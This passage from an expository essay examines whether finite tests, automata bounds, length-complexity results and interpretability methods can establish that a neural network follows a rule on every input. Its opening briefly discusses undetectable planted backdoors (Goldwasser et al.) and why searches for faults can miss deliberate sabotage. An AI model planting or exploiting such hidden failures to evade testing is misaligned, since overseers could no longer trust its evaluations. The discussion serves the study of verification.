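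Testers can reduce this problem by also running the search on old models whose natural faults were discovered later. For example, if a new search method fails to find the ring attack on the 2022 version of KataGo, it would deserve little trust when it finds nothing wrong with a newer program. The test is fair only if the searchers don't know about the attack, and it still can't check whether the method would find faults that nobody has ever found.

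*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls a model's training can plant failures that no efficient test can find. A search that finds nothing is therefore not a severe test for deliberate sabotage by a skilled developer, even if the same search finds every fault that a cooperative team has planted.

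## When can finitely many tests settle a claim about every input?

Statistical methods put an upper bound on how often a model fails, and severe tests rule out particular faults. Neither establishes claim 3, that a model is correct on every input, when the domain is unbounded. Two philosophical puzzles show why passing tests alone can't settle this claim, and computer scientists have since worked out which extra assumptions would allow tests to settle it.

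### Grue and quus

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman published a puzzle about an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim predicts that emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

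Kripke's quus, from 1982, does the same for arithmetic:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. All her past answers fit both addition and quus, a rule that gives 5 for 68 + 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic accepts the arithmetic but asks what fact about her past use of "plus" shows that she meant addition rather than quus.

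Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, apply this argument to language models. The training data correspond to the woman's past sums. Passing a held-out test doesn't solve the problem, because it only adds more cases to a finite record. A model that learns from ten-digit sums and passes a test on sums of 11 to 15 digits may still compute a rule that differs from addition at 16 digits.

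This is logically correct. But Barman and colleagues also conclude that we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use, and they present failures on long sums as what the puzzle predicts. The puzzle does not predict these failures, since it applies equally to people and to models that have passed every test so far. It also applies to the tests of abstraction and recursion that Barman and colleagues propose instead, because those tests are finite too.

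Their experiments do show that models can reach right answers without following a stated rule. They gave Qwen3-32B a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked it to write down every intermediate state. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 answers came with a correct series of states.

### Dispositions, biases and learning in the limit

Some philosophers reply to Kripke that what a person means depends on her dispositions, that is, what she would answer if asked. If a trained network's parameters are fixed and it always gives its most probable answer, it has a definite disposition for every input it can accept. Barman and colleagues object that nobody can tell a disposition to add from a disposition to "quadd". This objection is sound, but it concerns our evidence about the network, not whether there is a fact about how it would answer.

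Kripke also objected that people are disposed to make mistakes. A network that gets long sums wrong might be adding badly or computing some other function perfectly. Testers can mostly avoid this problem because they choose the intended rule and count every departure from it as a failure.

Another reply is that finite data can be enough for a learner whose inductive bias favours addition over every quus-like rule. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend its examples in some ways rather than others. Barman and colleagues show how much it can matter by training a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and comparing three ways of presenting the numbers.

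| Presentation | Up to 20 digits | 21–22 digits | 23–24 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Text with added numerical features | 99% | 73% | 10% |
| Text with each digit's column marked | 92% | 73% | 34% |

The column markers raise the model's score on the longest sums from 0 to 34 per cent, even though they don't specify how to carry. So a bias can bring a model closer to the intended rule, but the remaining errors show that a tester can't assume a helpful bias has picked out exactly that rule.

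A learner without any bias cannot generalise beyond its data. Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, claimed to prove that language models cannot learn the meaning of "every" from finite strings. One version of the proof assumes that, before training, all hypotheses about longer strings are equally likely, whatever is true of shorter ones. The model then can't learn anything about lists of eleven objects from lists of ten, but only because the assumption rules out any useful bias.

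Another version requires the model to give every correct string a probability above some fixed threshold, however long the string is. Long strings nearly always have low probabilities, but a model can still classify them. For example, a machine with two states can check whether every object in a list is blue. It starts in the "yes" state and moves permanently to "no" at the first object that isn't blue.

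The third reply comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 theory of learning in the limit. Suppose a learner has a list of all candidate rules and always picks the first one that fits the data so far. If addition is number 1,000 on the list, each of the 999 rules before it either is addition under another description or eventually gives a wrong answer. The learner therefore settles on addition at some point and never switches to a different rule.

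Barman and colleagues answer that this assumes words keep their meaning as the data grow, which the sceptic disputes. That assumption seems safe for a network with fixed parameters. The more serious problem for a tester is that there is no way to tell when the learner has reached the right rule, because a quus-like rule higher on the list may fail only on the next input.

### The shortest string that separates two automata

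A tester who knows that the model's rule can't be too complicated can work out when to stop. Deterministic finite automata, the simple machines that Weiss and colleagues extracted from recurrent networks, are the clearest case. If two automata with m and n states disagree on any string at all, they disagree on one with at most m + n − 2 symbols. To prove this, put the states of both automata into one collection and sort them:

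1. Put the accepting states in one group and the rejecting states in another. If all the states fall into one group, the automata never disagree.
2. Split a group whenever some symbol leads from two of its states to states in different groups. After k rounds of splitting, two states are in the same group exactly when no string of up to k symbols tells them apart.
3. Stop after a round that splits nothing, since any further round would only repeat the same check on the same groups.

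The states start in two groups. Each round that splits a group adds at least one more, and there can never be more than m + n groups, so at most m + n − 2 rounds can split anything. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that, no string separates them and the automata follow the same rule.

Parity, for example, is the two-state rule that accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it has an even number of 1s. A rival rule with six states counts the 1s up to five, then stops counting. It treats a string with six 1s as if it had five, so it wrongly rejects 111111. The two rules agree on every string of up to five symbols and first disagree at length six, which equals the bound of 2 + 6 − 2.

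A rival automaton that agrees with parity on all strings of up to 1,000 symbols, but differs on some longer string, must have at least 1,001 states. If the tester knows that the model behaves like an automaton with no more than 1,000 states, correct answers on all those shorter strings prove that it follows parity at every length. Such a limit would also let a tester give exact answers to the equivalence queries that Weiss and colleagues could only approximate when they used L*.

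### The Vasilevskii–Chow method

Testing every string is rarely practical. There are about two million strings of up to 20 binary symbols, and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of up to 100. M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 described a way to use far fewer tests. The tester has a correct automaton with n states, none of them redundant, and assumes that the model has at most k more. Each test string joins three parts:

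- a string that takes the correct automaton to one of its states, with or without one more symbol to test a move out of that state;
- any string of up to k symbols, to reach states that the correct automaton doesn't have;
- a string from a set that distinguishes all n states from one another, to check which state the model has reached.

For parity with no extra states, five strings are enough: the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The third part can be empty because the answer shows whether the automaton is in its "even" or "odd" state. Allowing four extra states raises the number of tests to 95, including 111111, which the six-state rival gets wrong.

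The method saves much more testing when the correct automaton is larger. Suppose it has 20 states and reads two symbols, and the model has at most 20 states. A tester who relied only on the m + n − 2 bound would need about 550 billion strings, while the Vasilevskii–Chow method needs at most 779. But that number roughly doubles with each extra state the model is allowed, to about 1.6 million for ten extra states and 1.7 trillion for 30. If the automaton read ten digits instead of two symbols, the number would grow about tenfold with each extra state.

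### Length complexity

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, extended the question from automata to other ways of describing rules, such as grammars and programs. They call the input length that a learner needs the length complexity. For descriptions of size at most c, it is

f(c) = max min { |w| : E(w) ≠ E′(w) }

Here E and E′ are two descriptions of size at most c that give different rules, and |w| is the length of an input w. The minimum is the length of the shortest input on which the two rules disagree, and the maximum is the largest such length over all pairs. If the intended rule and the model's rule both have descriptions of size at most c, testing every input up to length f(c) shows whether the rules are the same. For automata with up to c states, Chen and colleagues give a bound of 2c − 2, which follows from the argument above with m = n = c.

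The number f(c) always exists, because there are only finitely many descriptions of a given size. But a tester also needs to calculate it, or an upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues proved that this is possible exactly when an algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions give the same rule, assuming that a rule's output on any particular input can always be calculated from its description.

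If we can calculate a bound, we can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by trying every input up to that length. Conversely, if an algorithm can decide equivalence, we can apply it to every pair of descriptions of size at most c. For each pair that differs, we try longer and longer inputs until we find one on which they disagree, which must exist. The length of the longest of these inputs gives f(c).

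Context-free grammars describe nested structures, such as phrases within phrases. No algorithm can decide whether two of them generate the same strings, so this result implies that f(c) for these grammars eventually exceeds any function that a computer could calculate as c grows. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved a related limit, that no general algorithm can decide whether finitely many examples are enough to identify a given function within a known class.

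### Two-layer C-RASP programs

Theorists apply these ideas to Transformers using C-RASP, a version of the programming language RASP that can express the same rules as an idealised kind of Transformer. At each position in a string, a C-RASP program counts how many positions so far have some property, then compares or combines these counts. For example, one layer of counting is enough to check whether a string has more a's than b's.

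A two-layer program can recognise balanced brackets nested up to four deep. The first layer checks at every position that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones is between 0 and 4. The second checks that this condition never failed, and the program also checks that the total numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

Chen and colleagues found computable bounds for one-layer programs and for some two-layer programs. For one layer, the necessary length grows no faster than the square of the precision, which limits the size of the program's constants. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) then proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that two-layer programs in general have no computable bound.

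Yang and colleagues' proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to find a method for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a two-layer program that accepts a string only if the counts of its different letters form a solution. The program accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution. An algorithm that could tell whether a program is equivalent to one that rejects everything would therefore solve Hilbert's problem, so no such algorithm exists, and there is no computable bound.

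Two programs may disagree only on very long inputs, as the equation x² = 61y² + 1 shows. The equation's smallest solution in positive whole numbers is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. A fairly short program for this equation would reject every string of up to a billion letters, just like a program that always rejects, but it would accept some longer string.

The result extends to Transformers with two or more layers if their attention calculations become more precise as the input gets longer. It holds even for an ideal learner that sees every string up to some length and fits them all perfectly. It shows that no single formula or algorithm gives a sufficient length for every rule, though some rules may still be easy to verify.

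### Bounds for fixed precision

Real computers store each number with a fixed number of bits. Yang and colleagues show that fixed-precision Transformers have the same power as C-RASP programs that can add counts but not subtract one from another. Such a program can check whether a string has at least 1,000 a's, but it can't compare the numbers of a's and b's at every length. For these programs, testing strings up to a length exponential in the program's size is always enough, and in the worst case it is necessary.

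A program that accepts strings with at least 1,048,576 a's shows why the length can be exponential. The program is short, because that number has only 21 binary digits. But it rejects every string of fewer than 1,048,576 symbols, so only a string at least that long can distinguish it from a program that always rejects. Each extra binary digit in the threshold doubles that length.

In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) abbreviated repeated blocks in strings, so that a million a's becomes "a, 1,000,000 times". They proved that two different programs of this restricted kind always disagree on some string whose abbreviation is fairly short, and that the same holds for one-layer programs. A singly exponential number of test strings is therefore enough in both cases. Testing every string up to an exponential length would take a doubly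 exponential number of tests, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length.

Zetzsche and colleagues use this result to explain a puzzle about parity. Many theorists expect Transformers to generalise to longer inputs whenever C-RASP can express the rule. C-RASP can express parity restricted to strings with at most 50 a's, but in experiments Transformers don't generalise to longer inputs on this task. For parity with at most k a's, the researchers' bound on the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k. For checking whether a string has more than k a's, it grows only polynomially, and Transformers generalise much better on that task. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because an upper bound on the examples needed does not rule out that fewer would be enough.

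Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give bounds directly in terms of a Transformer's size. They compare a trained network, the student, with another that computes the intended rule, the teacher. If the two agree on every string up to length C, they agree on all strings. C is the smaller of two numbers, one of which is

C₁ = (rL + s choose s)

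where L is the number of layers in the student, s is the number of different symbols and r is a constant that depends on the number format. If rL were 1,000, C₁ would be about 500,000 for strings of two symbols and about 3 × 10²³ for strings of ten digits.

The proof turns the difference between the two networks into an automaton that can never return to a state it has left. If the networks ever disagree, some string takes the automaton to its "disagreement" state without repeating a state, so the shortest such string can't be longer than the longest chain of states. The same property prevents these Transformers from computing parity at every length, because a parity automaton has to keep switching between "even" and "odd".

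Henry and colleagues also cover the more realistic case of sampling strings instead of trying them all. If the networks disagree on at most a share ε of random strings up to a sufficiently large length K, they disagree on less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. If n random strings produced no disagreement, the rule of three would bound ε at about 3/n, and so the share at every greater length at about 9/n. But K has to be greater than C times the number of symbols, and the guarantee covers only random strings, which rarely contain features such as long carries.

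Using longer test strings can be far more effective at exposing a disagreement than using more short ones. In the worst case, the automaton must change state C times before a disagreement appears, and each random symbol causes a change with probability 1/s, where s is the number of symbols in the alphabet. With two symbols and C = 20, a string of 20 symbols has about a one in a million chance of causing enough changes, while a string of 40 has a 56 per cent chance.

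### Learners that read positions or counts

The preprint *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) explains length generalisation by whether a learner uses information about coordinates or coincidences. A coordinate is a quantity, such as a position or a count, that takes new values as inputs get longer. A coincidence is whether two things are the same, which has the same two possible answers at every length.

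One way to reverse a string is to store each symbol under its position and look the positions up in reverse order. A learner trained to do this on strings of up to 40 symbols has never encountered position 41. Another way is to keep a counter that goes up by one for each input symbol and down by one for each output symbol, and to look up only the symbol that came when the counter last had its current value. The learner never uses the value itself, so it can encounter only eight different situations, all of which already occur in strings of two symbols.

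A theorem by He and Wu shows that, for any learner that reads a coordinate and any training length, another learner behaves identically in every situation from training but gives a different answer on some longer input. The theorem also covers learners that read only coincidences, the current symbol and a limited set of states and stored records. For these learners, each task has a length N such that any learner that is correct on all inputs up to N is correct on every input its memory can hold.

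This second part resembles length complexity. A limited set of states and records allows only finitely many rules, and each wrong rule fails at some finite length. The theorem shows that N exists but gives no general way to calculate it. With unlimited memory, these learners can compute anything that a multi-tape Turing machine can compute in step with its input, so there is presumably no computable bound for them either. The first part shows only that the training data can't exclude the misleading twin, not that training will produce it.

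He and Wu trained neural controllers that move counters without seeing their values. Across their tasks, 30 training runs succeeded on strings of up to 40 symbols, and 27 of these also averaged at least 99 per cent on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. None of the 19 Transformer runs that succeeded in training reached that average on the longer strings. Controllers trained to reverse strings of at most five symbols reversed a million symbols without error once He and Wu gave them larger counters.

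For binary addition, He and Wu calculate that inputs of up to nine symbols include every situation that arises in the correct procedure. But when they used ordinary training on sums of up to ten symbols, their controllers learned a quus-like rule that agreed with addition on the training sums and departed from it on longer ones, more often in the higher digits.

Training on sums of up to 20 symbols nearly removed the problem. The new controllers added 99.2 to 100 per cent of pairs of 100-digit binary numbers correctly, so some runs still made errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee exactness here, because it assumes a limited set of discrete states. The controllers had 256 continuously varying units, and noise during training only pushed them towards discrete values.

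He and Wu also devised a test that can detect reliance on a coordinate using only short inputs. The tester adds the same amount to every reading of a counter, or to the step number given to the learner, so that a short input carries the numbers of a long one, and then checks whether any answers change. When controllers for modular arithmetic received the step number, shifting it changed 33 to 55 per cent of their answers on short inputs. The accuracy of these controllers fell to between 29 and 67 per cent at length 500. Controllers for reversal, duplication and stack operations also received the step number, but shifting it changed at most 0.05 per cent of their answers, and they made no errors at length 500.

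This shift test could also be useful for models other than these controllers. In a Transformer that numbers its positions, for example, a tester could start the numbering at 400 instead of 1. The test requires access to the quantity being shifted, and it could miss a count that the network keeps somewhere else.

### Do trained networks meet these assumptions?

Every network on a real computer is technically a finite automaton. But a recurrent network with 256 units and 32 bits per unit could have up to 2⁸¹⁹², or about 10²⁴⁶⁶, states. The m + n − 2 bound still holds for this network, but it is too large to use for testing. To get a practical bound, a tester would have to show that the network uses only a small number of states, and passing ordinary tests doesn't show that.

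The bounds for Transformers have similar problems. Real Transformers do have fixed precision, but Henry and colleagues' analysis leaves out position numbers and layer normalisation, a common operation. Their alternative to C₁ doesn't depend on the number of symbols, but it includes vᵈ⁺¹, where v is the number of values in the number format and d is the width of an attention head. For 8-bit numbers and a width of 64, that is up to 256⁶⁵, or about 10¹⁵⁶.

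A tester might instead hope that training favours the simplest rule that fits the data. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that always chooses the simplest rule needs the shortest possible training inputs. It is not known whether the usual training methods behave like this, and Zhu and Chiang (2026) give some reason to doubt it in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*. They worked out, for one-layer Transformers, the share of parameter settings within fixed limits that solves a task perfectly on every input of length n. They then trained networks on inputs of up to 51 symbols and tested them on inputs ten times that length.

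| Task | Share of settings that are exact at length n | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | does not shrink | 100% |
| Decide whether most symbols are 1s | shrinks like 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Return the symbol at a requested position | shrinks like 1/n³ | 60% |
| Same task, adjusted network | shrinks like 1/n | 85% |

For the third task, making the inputs ten times as long reduces the share of exact settings by a factor of about 1,000. If training amounted to a random choice among the settings that work at the shorter length, the result would nearly always fail at the longer length, and quus-like settings would be the norm. But training isn't a random choice. Zhu and Chiang also found one exception to the pattern, in which a different way of encoding positions made the share for the majority task shrink faster, but accuracy was slightly higher.

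### Finite context windows

A language model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window, so it has finitely many possible inputs. If the model has fixed parameters and no outside help, a tester could in principle settle a claim about every input by trying them all. Zetzsche and colleagues also show that any C-RASP program, once restricted to inputs below a fixed length, can be rewritten as a program of the kind that has a computable bound.

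In practice this changes very little. There are 10¹⁰⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 50 digits, and a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 128,000 has about 10⁶⁴⁰,⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. As the window grows, the rewritten C-RASP program gets larger and may need more tests. A quus-like rule can also depart from addition at 40 digits, well inside the window. A harness that stores text outside the model and feeds it back in pieces can make the whole system's domain unbounded again.

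### Separating a small controller from its memory

A more promising approach keeps the part that learns the rule small and gives it an unlimited external memory. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained small controllers that work on a grid much as a person does sums on squared paper. At each step, the controller reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. Its training examples show what a correct program reads, writes and does at each step, but not the program's internal states. This is much more information than the final answers alone would provide.

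For binary addition, Papazov and colleagues trained controllers on only 25 examples, with numbers of up to three digits. The trained controllers passed tests on numbers of up to 5,000 digits. At each length, the tests covered ten random pairs and every pair of numbers made by repeating a single digit, such as 777 + 333 in decimal. They included the repeated-digit pairs because the Neural GPU had done well on random sums but failed on some of these.

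These tests are finite, so to support the claim about every input, Papazov and colleagues extracted a controller with a few discrete states from each trained network and proved that the controller behaves exactly like the correct program. Extending the proof to the original networks requires further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

The extracted controllers meet the assumption behind the automaton bounds because each is a small automaton that reads one symbol at a time, even though the whole system can add numbers of any length. A tester could feed the same sequences of symbols directly to the controller and to the correct program, and a bound much like m + n − 2 would determine how long the sequences have to be. If the outputs matched on all of these sequences, the system would be correct on every sum, provided the grid worked as intended.

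## Does examining how the model computes settle more than testing does?

Papazov and colleagues worked out what their controllers do at each step, which let them prove something about sums they had never tried. Knowing the steps is evidence for claim 4, that a model follows a particular procedure, and in their case it also supported claim 3. Researchers who look inside larger networks usually get weaker evidence than a proof.

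### Behavioural and representational systematicity

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which shows in a model's answers, from representational systematicity, which is a property of the internal states behind the answers. They describe three ways in which the two can be related:

- The test can be passed without systematicity. Neither a pass nor a failure is then evidence about the model's representations.
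- The test really requires systematicity, and the model passes. Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that its representations are systematic, but only an inspection could confirm this.
- The test really requires systematicity, and the model fails. It may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them.

Some evidence suggests that networks can have a useful representation without using it. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a Transformer on a task governed by a few hidden variables. They could decode these variables from the network's internal state, but the network still failed on unfamiliar combinations of them. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

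Researchers usually read off such variables with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from the network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that it affects the network's answers. Vegner and colleagues note that probes can even recover properties that are only random noise in the data. To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see how its answers change.

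### Weight masks

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, asked whether a network that needs the same operation twice uses the same parameters both times. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network on a whole task, then freeze its parameters.
2. Choose one part of the task and train a mask, which either keeps or removes each parameter. A penalty for every parameter kept pushes the mask to remove whatever this part of the task doesn't need.
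3. Run the network with only the kept parameters, or with only the removed ones, and see what it can still do.

In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to take four two-digit numbers, a, b, c and d, and give the last two digits of a + b and of c + d. Each pair had its own input and output units. The trained networks got practically every sum right. The researchers then removed the parameters that the mask had kept for the first pair. A recurrent network now scored 2 per cent on the first pair but still 100 per cent on the second. A feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of layers once, scored 20 per cent on the first pair and 94 per cent on the second. Both networks had apparently learned addition separately for each pair.

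The separate input units might explain part of this result, because removing the first pair's inputs ruins its sums whatever the middle layers do. So they also removed only middle-layer parameters, from networks that kept the connections needed for both pairs. The recurrent network then scored 16 per cent on one pair and 97 per cent on the other. The feedforward network scored 7 and 62 per cent, so its two adders were less clearly separate. As a control, they copied one pair's input and output connections to the other pair, which forces the middle layers to process both pairs in the same way. The masks then showed almost complete sharing, so the method can detect sharing.

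It is harder to explain why the networks got about 90 per cent of both pairs right when the same middle-layer parameters were removed but the input and output layers were left completely unmasked. A mask therefore finds one set of parameters that is enough for a task, but other sets may be enough too.

A network with two adders can get every sum right, so claim 3 can be true of it even though it doesn't reuse a single procedure. The difference matters to a tester because tests of the first pair are also evidence about the second if both pairs go through one adder, whereas two adders each need their own tests.

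Csordás and colleagues also applied masks to SCAN. They trained networks on the random split, where "jump" appears in many commands. Then they trained a mask on the training commands of the "jump" split, where "jump" appears only alone. If a network carried out "jump twice" in the same way as "run twice", the mask should have kept the connections needed for both. Instead, accuracy on the longer "jump" commands fell sharply, and the mask had removed almost half of the recurrent network's output connections for JUMP.

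Unlike Lake and Baroni's networks, these networks were trained on plenty of evidence that "jump" is a verb like any other, and they still seem to have used separate parameters for particular combinations. But I don't think the result is decisive. The mask removes any connection that the network doesn't need for the "jump" split's training commands. That might include connections that a rule-following network needs only for keeping JUMP ahead of the other actions in long commands. The same doubt applies to another experiment on five kinds of mathematics problem, in which masks trained on easy problems did worse on hard ones.

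### How language models do arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They mainly studied Llama3-8B, which reads any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

The researchers looked for a circuit, meaning a small set of components that accounts for most of the model's performance on a task. For each component, they recorded its activity on one prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", inserted it while the model was processing another, such as "226 − 68 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. They found that a few components carry the numbers and the operator to the final position. There, units called neurons in the middle and later layers raise the score of the right answer.

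To check the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside it with average values and calculated its faithfulness:

F = [N(circuit) − N(nothing)] / [N(whole model) − N(nothing)]

Here N is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any answer, and "nothing" means that every component is set to its average. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96. This is high, but it doesn't mean that the circuit alone gets 96 per cent of the prompts right, because it gets a prompt right only when the right answer has the highest score.

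About 200 neurons per layer were enough for each operation. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it lies in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons together raise the score of 158, and no single neuron determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could match 91 per cent of the important neurons to one of their heuristic types.

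They tested the idea by switching neurons off. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, on prompts that fit that type's pattern, and usually did less damage on other prompts. Switching off neurons of several types that fit a particular prompt did far more damage than switching off the same number of other neurons. This is much better evidence than a probe could provide, because it shows that the neurons affect the answers.

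Other researchers reported in 2024 that language models add by using features that repeat at regular intervals, like waves. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such features exist but consider them only part of the mechanism. They add that their own conclusion may not hold for models that read one digit at a time. The carrying procedure works on separate digits, which a model doesn't receive if it reads 226 as one token.

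The domain of their experiments contains only the 501,501 additions of whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000, so a computer could try them all. That would settle claim 3 for this domain, and the circuit would add nothing. The circuit is relevant to what would happen outside the domain. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with ten-digit numbers, so good scores on short sums give little reason to expect good scores on long ones. But the model reads a ten-digit number as several tokens and may handle it with components that Nikankin and colleagues didn't study.

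### Equal scores and different circuits

Two mechanisms that give the same answers on a test may give different answers later. He and colleagues found a case of this in their networks trained on invented facts. To answer when Barack's wife was born, for example, a network could first identify Michelle and then look up her year of birth. They decoded the network's state in the middle layers to see whether it represented the right intermediate person, such as Michelle in this example.

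Networks that had trained for a very long time represented the intermediate person in their middle layers. Another network, given extra training questions that used the held-out facts only in the second step, reached comparable scores on the held-out questions without representing that person there. When the researchers taught both kinds of network new facts, those that represented the intermediate person could immediately use a new fact in the first step of a question. The other network memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones. Inspecting the middle layers had revealed a difference between the networks that the original scores did not.

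Even the networks with the intermediate step could not use a new fact for the second step, although they still identified the right intermediate person. Finding the expected circuit was good evidence of how these networks handled familiar facts, but it was not good evidence that they could apply the same procedure to every fact.

### Histories that should be equivalent

A tester can also learn something about a model's internal state without looking inside the model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, based two tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In this theorem, two strings are equivalent for a given language if adding the same continuation to both always gives results that are both in the language or both outside it. A finite automaton can recognise the language if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings,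 and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

Parity has two classes. The strings 0 and 11 belong to one class because both contain an even number of 1s, so adding the same symbols to each always gives the same answer. The strings 1 and 10 belong to the other because both contain an odd number of 1s, so adding those same symbols to them gives the opposite answer. Balanced brackets have infinitely many classes, because each depth of nesting needs its own.

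Vafa and colleagues turned this into a compression test and a distinction test. In the compression test, two histories lead to the same state, and the model should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two histories lead to different states, and if a continuation is possible after only one history, the model should allow it there and reject it after the other.

Checking only the next step can miss serious faults. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, and a model always gives every column a probability of one in seven. The model has no information about the board, yet all its moves are legal until a column is full, so it is right for more than 99 per cent of possible boards.

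For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each network had to predict the turns from a given starting point to a given destination. One network trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. With no detours, between 96 and 99 per cent of the networks' routes were valid, even between places that had not been paired in training. The last row of the table shows the results when each turn had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a random legal one.

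| Measure | Shortest routes | Simulated traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same state treated alike (compression) | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinguishing continuations recognised (distinction) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |

The first two networks seem to have learned to produce good routes without learning a consistent map. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes, and the results included streets that pointed in impossible directions or passed over other streets. As a check, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the random-walk network made mistakes. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional random mistakes.

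The compression test is very strict. Vafa and colleagues drew 30 continuations from the network after one of two histories. If any continuation contained a turn that the network gave a probability below 1 per cent after the other history, the comparison counted as a failure. The random-walk network failed half of these comparisons but handled moderate detours perfectly. A low compression score therefore shows that a network's behaviour is not fully consistent, but it does not show how much the inconsistency matters in use.

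In this experiment, testing settled more than probing the networks' internals did. The compression and distinction tests, which use only the networks' outputs, revealed the problem that the probe did not reveal. The probe's result alone might suggest that the networks keep track of where they are on a map, because it found the right intersection more than 90 per cent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in eight language models, none newer than 2024, on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated those sets alike only 21 per cent of the time. The other models did so between 8 and 53 per cent of the time.

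### Proofs about inputs that nobody has run

A network's parameters determine its answer to every input, so a proof about the parameters can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very simple task, returning the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network was a one-layer Transformer with about 8,300 parameters and a single attention head, the component that draws information from other positions. They trained 151 of these networks, which were right on 99.92 per cent of the possible inputs on average.

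Each network's attention head gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. The network therefore usually outputs the largest number.

Gross and colleagues could prove a guarantee by running all 16.8 million inputs, but they also found shorter proofs. Suppose the input is 50, 7, 12, 3. The network is right if the answer 50 scores higher than every wrong answer. Leaving aside the order of the numbers, each number in the input adds a fixed amount, positive or negative, to the lead of 50 over a given wrong answer, as long as the last number stays the same. Let these amounts be A for the 50, B for the 3, C for a 7 and D for a 12. If the network is right on 50, 7, 7, 3 and on 50, 12, 12, 3, then

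A + B + 2C > 0 and A + B + 2D > 0

Adding the two inequalities and dividing by two gives A + B + C + D > 0, so we know the network is also right on 50, 7, 12, 3 without running that input. Checking sequences with at most three different numbers is enough, and the proof accounts for order by assuming the least favourable order.

Gross and colleagues made the proofs even shorter by treating parts of the network as simpler than they are and assuming the worst case for whatever the simplification left out. For each proof, the table gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations and the average accuracy it guarantees.

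| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Simplify further, with careful limits on the errors | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with cruder limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because the worst cases add up. With the cruder limits, for example, the proof assumes the worst value for each of two quantities, even when those values can't occur together. This gets worse when several approximations follow one another. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the individual errors were small, but assuming that they combined in the worst possible way made the guarantee worthless. They expect this to be a major obstacle in larger networks, where there may be no short explanation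 of why such errors mostly cancel out.

The method saves the most computation on longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, far too many to perform. The proof based on three different numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent.

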